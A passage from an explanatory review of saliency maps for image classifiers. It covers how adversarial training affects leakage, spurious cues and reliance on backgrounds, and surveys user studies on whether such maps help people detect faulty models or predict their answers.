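| Penalty on curvature | 4.258 | 98.48 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56 | 21.14 |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, multi-step attacks | 2.313 | 98.97 | 28.05 |
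| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.259 | 93.05 | 29.36 |

Adversarial training with multi-step attacks reduced leakage by 37 per cent, a large reduction but smaller than the near-total one suggested by Shah and colleagues' pictures. The gradient penalty made the network much harder to attack but barely reduced leakage. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. Smoother networks also leaked, so high curvature does not seem to be the cause.

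The measure does not compare the null block's scores with the digit's, so it could be lower for a network with smaller logits even if the map looked the same. The choice of measure may also favor the penalty that Yang and colleagues propose. The penalty reduces the gradient of $\log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which contains the part that the softmax shift adds to every logit. If some of the leakage lies in that shared part, the penalty could remove it from the maps without changing how the network chooses between digits.

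*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) presents a method for reducing leakage by editing a trained network. The method uses a pair of images, one with the unwanted pattern and one without, to find the layer most responsible for the difference in output, and then adjusts that layer's weights. Leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417, and accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. A penalty meant to make the network robust reduced leakage only to 3.417 and lowered accuracy to 94 per cent. The paper interprets leakage as a sign that the network uses the null block in its decisions, but this is doubtful, because blanking the block hardly affected the predictions in the original experiment.

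### Planting a misleading cue

In BlockMNIST, the part of the image that should be ignored carries no information, but many real failures involve a spurious cue, which predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, a network might recognise arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone who did not know about it.

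They used hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on it if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the cue. Their normal networks switched fewer than 10 per cent of the images for every cue and class.

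The maps were compared using SSIM, where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for the tag. A tag-only map marks only the tag, so it is the ideal explanation for a network that relies on the tag.

| Comparison | Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, compared with a tag-only map | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
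| Normal network, compared with a tag-only map | Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| The two networks' maps of images without a tag | Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it both for networks that relied on it and for normal networks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was closer to the tag-only map for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, as Clark and colleagues also found with watermarks. When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on it.

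Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the maps don't reveal the problem on such images because they resemble a normal network's maps. This conclusion is fair for guided backpropagation but less so for plain gradients, whose similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 are mostly in the range the researchers call weak. The low scores would still not help the user much, because the user has no normal network to compare with.

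A map of one image also cannot mark a cue that is missing from it, even when the cue's absence explains the network's error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to tell sheep from cows using training pictures in which the sheep had a red square in the corner. It then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A search for the training images that most influenced one such error found sheep with the red square, and maps of those images highlighted the square. This method can reveal an unknown cue if someone looks at the training images it finds.

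*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) tests for a shortcut across a whole dataset instead of one image at a time. Its method can include cues that people cannot see, but the user must already suspect the shortcut.

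### Whether users noticed the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, results from TCAV (a method that measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects a class), the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

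| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, network relying on a cue | Told, normal network | Told, network relying on a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty network, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it. SmoothGrad maps may have helped a little, because the faulty network's median rating was one point lower than the normal network's whether or not participants knew about the cues. But that lower rating was 3, which is neutral and too weak a warning for a hospital.

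The study used ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether a robust network's maps would have been more helpful. Those maps might mark a useless tag less often, as in BlockMNIST. But a robust network may also rely more on a *useful* tag than a standard network does.

### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found that robust ResNets were relatively more sensitive to backgrounds than standard ones. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of the object in each, and added random noise to either the object or the background. If $a_{bg}$ and $a_{fg}$ are a network's accuracies with noise on the background and on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

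$$\frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy. For example, accuracies of 80 and 60 per cent give 0.33. Dividing by this maximum allows a fair comparison between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. Robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of the groups tested, although every network was at least 90 per cent accurate on clean images. Robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey.

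*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the number, and spurious features, which only correlate with it.

Suppose a core feature and a background feature are almost always equal, like the two matching pixels earlier, and the model should output their common value. With a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change, spreading the weight over both features again makes the model harder to attack, so adversarial training favours using the background as well. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each feature, adversarial training doesn't favour spreading the weight. But if the background feature is three times as large as the core feature, the weights $(0, \tfrac13)$ give the right output and reduce the effect of the attack from $\epsilon$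 to $\epsilon/3$, so adversarial training favours the background over the core feature.

They tested 20 robust ResNets trained on ImageNet, ten with a limit on the total change to an image and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for the standard network in nine of the ten networks with the total limit and five of the ten with the per-pixel limit. For one robust ResNet50, it fell by 18.9 per cent of its starting value, compared with 9.7 per cent for the standard version.

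The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95 per cent of the training images show land birds on land or waterbirds on water. Swapping the backgrounds hurt all ten networks with a limit on the total change more than it hurt the standard networks. The same was true of six of the ten networks with a limit on the change to each pixel. The researchers retrained only the last layer for this test, so it mainly measures how useful the networks' existing features were for separating birds from backgrounds.

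A spurious cue can improve adversarial robustness. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class. Networks trained with a more predictive tint were more accurate under adversarial attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

The effect varies with the cue and the kind of robust training. Yang and colleagues found that a penalty on the input gradient raised accuracy on the hardest group of celebrity photographs from 50 to 83 per cent. In this group, hair colour did not match the usual pattern for the person's gender. On Waterbirds, the same penalty lowered accuracy on the hardest group from 63 to 58 per cent.

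These results are compatible with those from BlockMNIST and from the experiment that used the letter A as a distractor. The null block and the letter carry no information about the label, so a robust network loses nothing by ignoring them. Using a background that helps predict the label can make a network harder to attack, so robust training may make the network rely on the background more. A faithful map of such a network should show more of the background, which would make the map look less sensible to a person expecting to see only the object.

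Grad-CAM maps did not show that the robust ResNets were more sensitive to backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlined objects, and the average overlap was similar across networks, even though the networks responded very differently to noise. The input gradient might show the difference. A researcher could test this by comparing the gradients of two robust networks, one that relies on a planted tag and one that ignores it, a pair much like the object and scene networks.

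## How people judge and use clean maps

Studies with human participants have tested whether people like a saliency map or trust a model more after seeing it, and whether the map helps them do something, such as spot a faulty model or predict its next answer. People can like a map, or trust a model more because of it, even when the map doesn't help them with such tasks.

### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

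*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares three networks on each of three image sets: small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The first network had standard training, the second had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training and an extra block near the input. This block blurs the feature maps, mixes them using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. Because the blur is part of the network, the plain gradient is still the exact slope of the model that makes the prediction.

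The researchers measured stability in two ways. First, they added noise that left the predicted label unchanged and compared the maps before and after using SSIM. The standard networks were the least stable, adversarial training helped, and the blur helped further, most clearly on ImageNette. The second measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits:

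$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the list of logits, and $x'$ is any slightly altered image that keeps the same label. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means the map changes a lot while the output changes little.

The table gives the results for plain gradients. Sparsity is close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the importance. The ROAD score is the average fall in performance as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced using the method of Rong and colleagues, so a higher score is better.

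| Images | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD score | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
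| | ROAD score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD score | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets but less stable relative to the output. The blur restored some of that stability, though very little on CIFAR-10, and the standard networks' maps were still the most stable by this measure.

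The loss of stability may partly come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose a small alteration changes the maps of two networks by the same proportion, but moves the logits by 0.2 in the standard network and by 0.1 in the robust one. The robust network then gets a value twice as bad, although its map is just as steady. The formula also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2. This affects sparse maps more because many of their scores are near zero.

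The ROAD scores only weakly support the idea that adversarial training makes plain gradients more faithful. Their score rose on CIFAR-10, stayed the same on ImageNette and fell slightly on the clothing pictures. The earlier objections to comparing such scores between networks also apply. Within each network, integrated gradients scored well above plain gradients. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 0.42 for the standard network and 0.49 for each of the other two.

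### What 65 students preferred

The same researchers then surveyed 65 graduate students who had at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students saw plain gradient maps for ten clothing pictures and ten CIFAR-10 photographs, with one map from each of the three networks, and did not know which network produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation. Finally, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

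| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training raised the ratings for information and trust by about a point each. The blur added a third of a point for information but only 0.06 for trust, a tiny gain even though the paper reports it as statistically significant. The best trust rating was still close to neutral.

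These ratings are good evidence that the maps of robust networks are easier to read, but not that they are faithful. The students saw only the image and the map and could not test the networks. They would presumably have given the same map the same rating if it had come from a different network or if a person had drawn it. Some praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

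The networks with higher trust ratings were also less accurate. On both sets of images in the survey, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on ordinary images as the standard ones. Choosing a network by how trustworthy its maps looked could still be sensible if attacks were a serious concern, but the students were not judging resistance to attacks.

### Matching a skin lesion

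Researchers have also judged the maps of robust networks by eye. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort photographs of skin lesions into melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. They looked for "visual coherence", meaning that a map highlights mostly the lesion instead of the skin around it. The robust networks' maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. One map also followed variations in colour, a common sign of melanoma. Margeloiu and colleagues take this as a hint that robust networks base their predictions on the lesion.

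A map that matches the lesion is plausible because a doctor would look at the lesion, but it is faithful only if it shows what the network used. If a network recognises melanoma partly from hairs in the photograph, a faithful map would mark the hairs and look incoherent, while a map confined to the lesion would look better but hide the network's use of hairs. Some of the robust networks' maps did mark hairs and dark areas. Margeloiu and colleagues count these marks as failures of the maps and call the hairs irrelevant to the prediction, but they did not check whether the networks used the hairs.

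One experiment, an occlusion test, bears on whether robust networks look only at the lesion. For a robust network trained with an attack budget of 4.5, hiding patches lowered the predicted probability mainly when the patches covered the lesion. For networks with budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the drops were not concentrated on the lesion. The result is inconclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that robust networks in general look only at the lesion.

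The gradient maps also changed with the attack budget and even with the random seed used in training. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget, the one that gives the clearest map. But each budget produces a different network, so choosing the clearest map for each patient could mean showing the doctor an explanation of a network that did not make the diagnosis. The researchers warn that doctors could become overconfident, and say the method is not ready for real use.

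### Raising trust in a biased model

Overconfidence is a greater danger when someone designs the explanation to produce it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this on law students familiar with bail decisions. It used short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model's predictions, rather than gradient maps.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. They then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the other two. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

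| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and court record | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with jail and court record, without race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations agreed with the model on 97 to 99 per cent of new cases, because other facts in the data could stand in for race and gender. The proof that such explanations exist uses two inputs that are always equal. The model uses one and the explanation names the other, much like the two matching pixels in earlier examples.

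Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. It rose sharply when the explanation left them out, even though the instructions warned that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Six other students explored several explanations interactively, and only one trusted the model. The experiment does not show that a saliency map would have the same effect, but the bank's manipulated gradient could reassure an inspector in the same way.

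### Finding faulty models

A more demanding test is whether maps help people reject a bad model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling it.

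One model was normal, another had random weights in its last layer, and a third was trained on random labels. A fourth was trained on photographs in which each dog breed always appeared in front of the same background, such as beagles in a canyon. In the last condition, the normal model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the models that gave obviously wrong breeds. The reasons they chose show they relied on the labels and rarely on the maps. The model that had learned the backgrounds was the real test of the maps, and its mean ratings depended heavily on the type of map.

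| Map | Normal model | Model that learned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, participants rated the faulty model well below the normal one, so these maps probably helped. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants were unsure about the faulty model and that some still recommended it. In their later study of unknown cues, they argue that the harder task is identifying the misleading cue in the first place.

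Changing the type of map lowered the normal model's rating by a point, although the model was the same. Most participants who judged the background model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This reaction was useful because the fault was in the background. But it would also lead people to mark down a sound model with a noisy gradient and to miss a faulty model with a tidy map.

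The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show exactly how much the maps added. Participants could also recognise wrong breeds for themselves, and might rely more on maps in a field they knew less about.

Another experiment in the paper shows how little people can learn from a map's general appearance. The researchers computed plain gradient maps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a similar overall structure, with an average SSIM of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of only about 0.001.

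### Accepting or rejecting a classifier's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people correct a classifier. They asked 320 members of the public 30 test questions each. Each question showed a photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the people saw ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

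Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels that keeps the score for the class high. A third kind of map came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in any picture so, like the edge detector in the randomisation tests, it contains no information about the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

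The first two results columns give participants' average accuracy. The other two cover only unaltered dog photographs and show how often participants were correct when the network's label was right and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet (%) | Dogs (%) | Dogs, label right (%) | Dogs, label wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
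| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, people did not do significantly better with either map of the classifier than with the map that ignored it. On the dog images, they did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation maps or the similar photographs than with no explanation. The researchers included many errors and adversarial images, so about two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any group was on the dog images.

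Judging by the last two columns, this may be because the two maps of the classifier made people more willing to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. A heat map on the dog's head looks like a reason to believe the label, but it doesn't show what about the head suggests one breed instead of another.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for the mix of easy and hard photographs found in practice, without adversarial images. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and those with heat maps did better still, reaching up to 88.8 per cent. So heat maps can help with familiar objects. But the map that ignored the classifier also improved accuracy, so at least part of the benefit did not come from information about the network's decision. On the dog photographs,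 people with any of the heat maps did worse than the simple rule.

They then checked whether maps that fit the object were more useful. For each correctly classified photograph, they measured how well the map matched a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlation between this match and the accuracy of people's decisions ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so the match was a poor guide to usefulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, it is also a poor measure of faithfulness.

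Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients and integrated gradients after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They used only a standard network, and a robust network's gradients might have passed the pilot, so the study does not settle whether clean input gradients would help.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested input gradients in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants first studied images with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new images without seeing maps. To do well, they had to have learned something general about how the classifier decides.

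In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used kinds of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, so 1.20 means 20 per cent more accurate. The control map marks eye-catching parts of the image and contains no information about the network.

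| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where people needed to know little more than which part of the image the network used. None of the maps helped on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues' faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would be useful. A faithful map can evidently be useless to people who cannot work out what information the network used from the marked area.

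The SmoothGrad result is some evidence that cleaner maps could help. SmoothGrad explains the same network as the plain gradient, but its maps are easier to read, and they were clearly more useful for the huskies and wolves, though not for the leaves. A robust network's gradient might help in the same way. But robust training also changes the network, so a fair test would have to check that people weren't doing better only because the robust network was easier to predict.

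Such mixed results are typical. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or did harm. In tasks that involved understanding the AI, the benefits appeared mostly when the AI was wrong, but in image classification they appeared mostly when it was right, as one would expect if maps make people more willing to agree with the AI. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference. Only about 9 per cent of the studies tested experts in the subject of the images, such as doctors, so there is much less evidence about the people for whom a misleading map could matter most.
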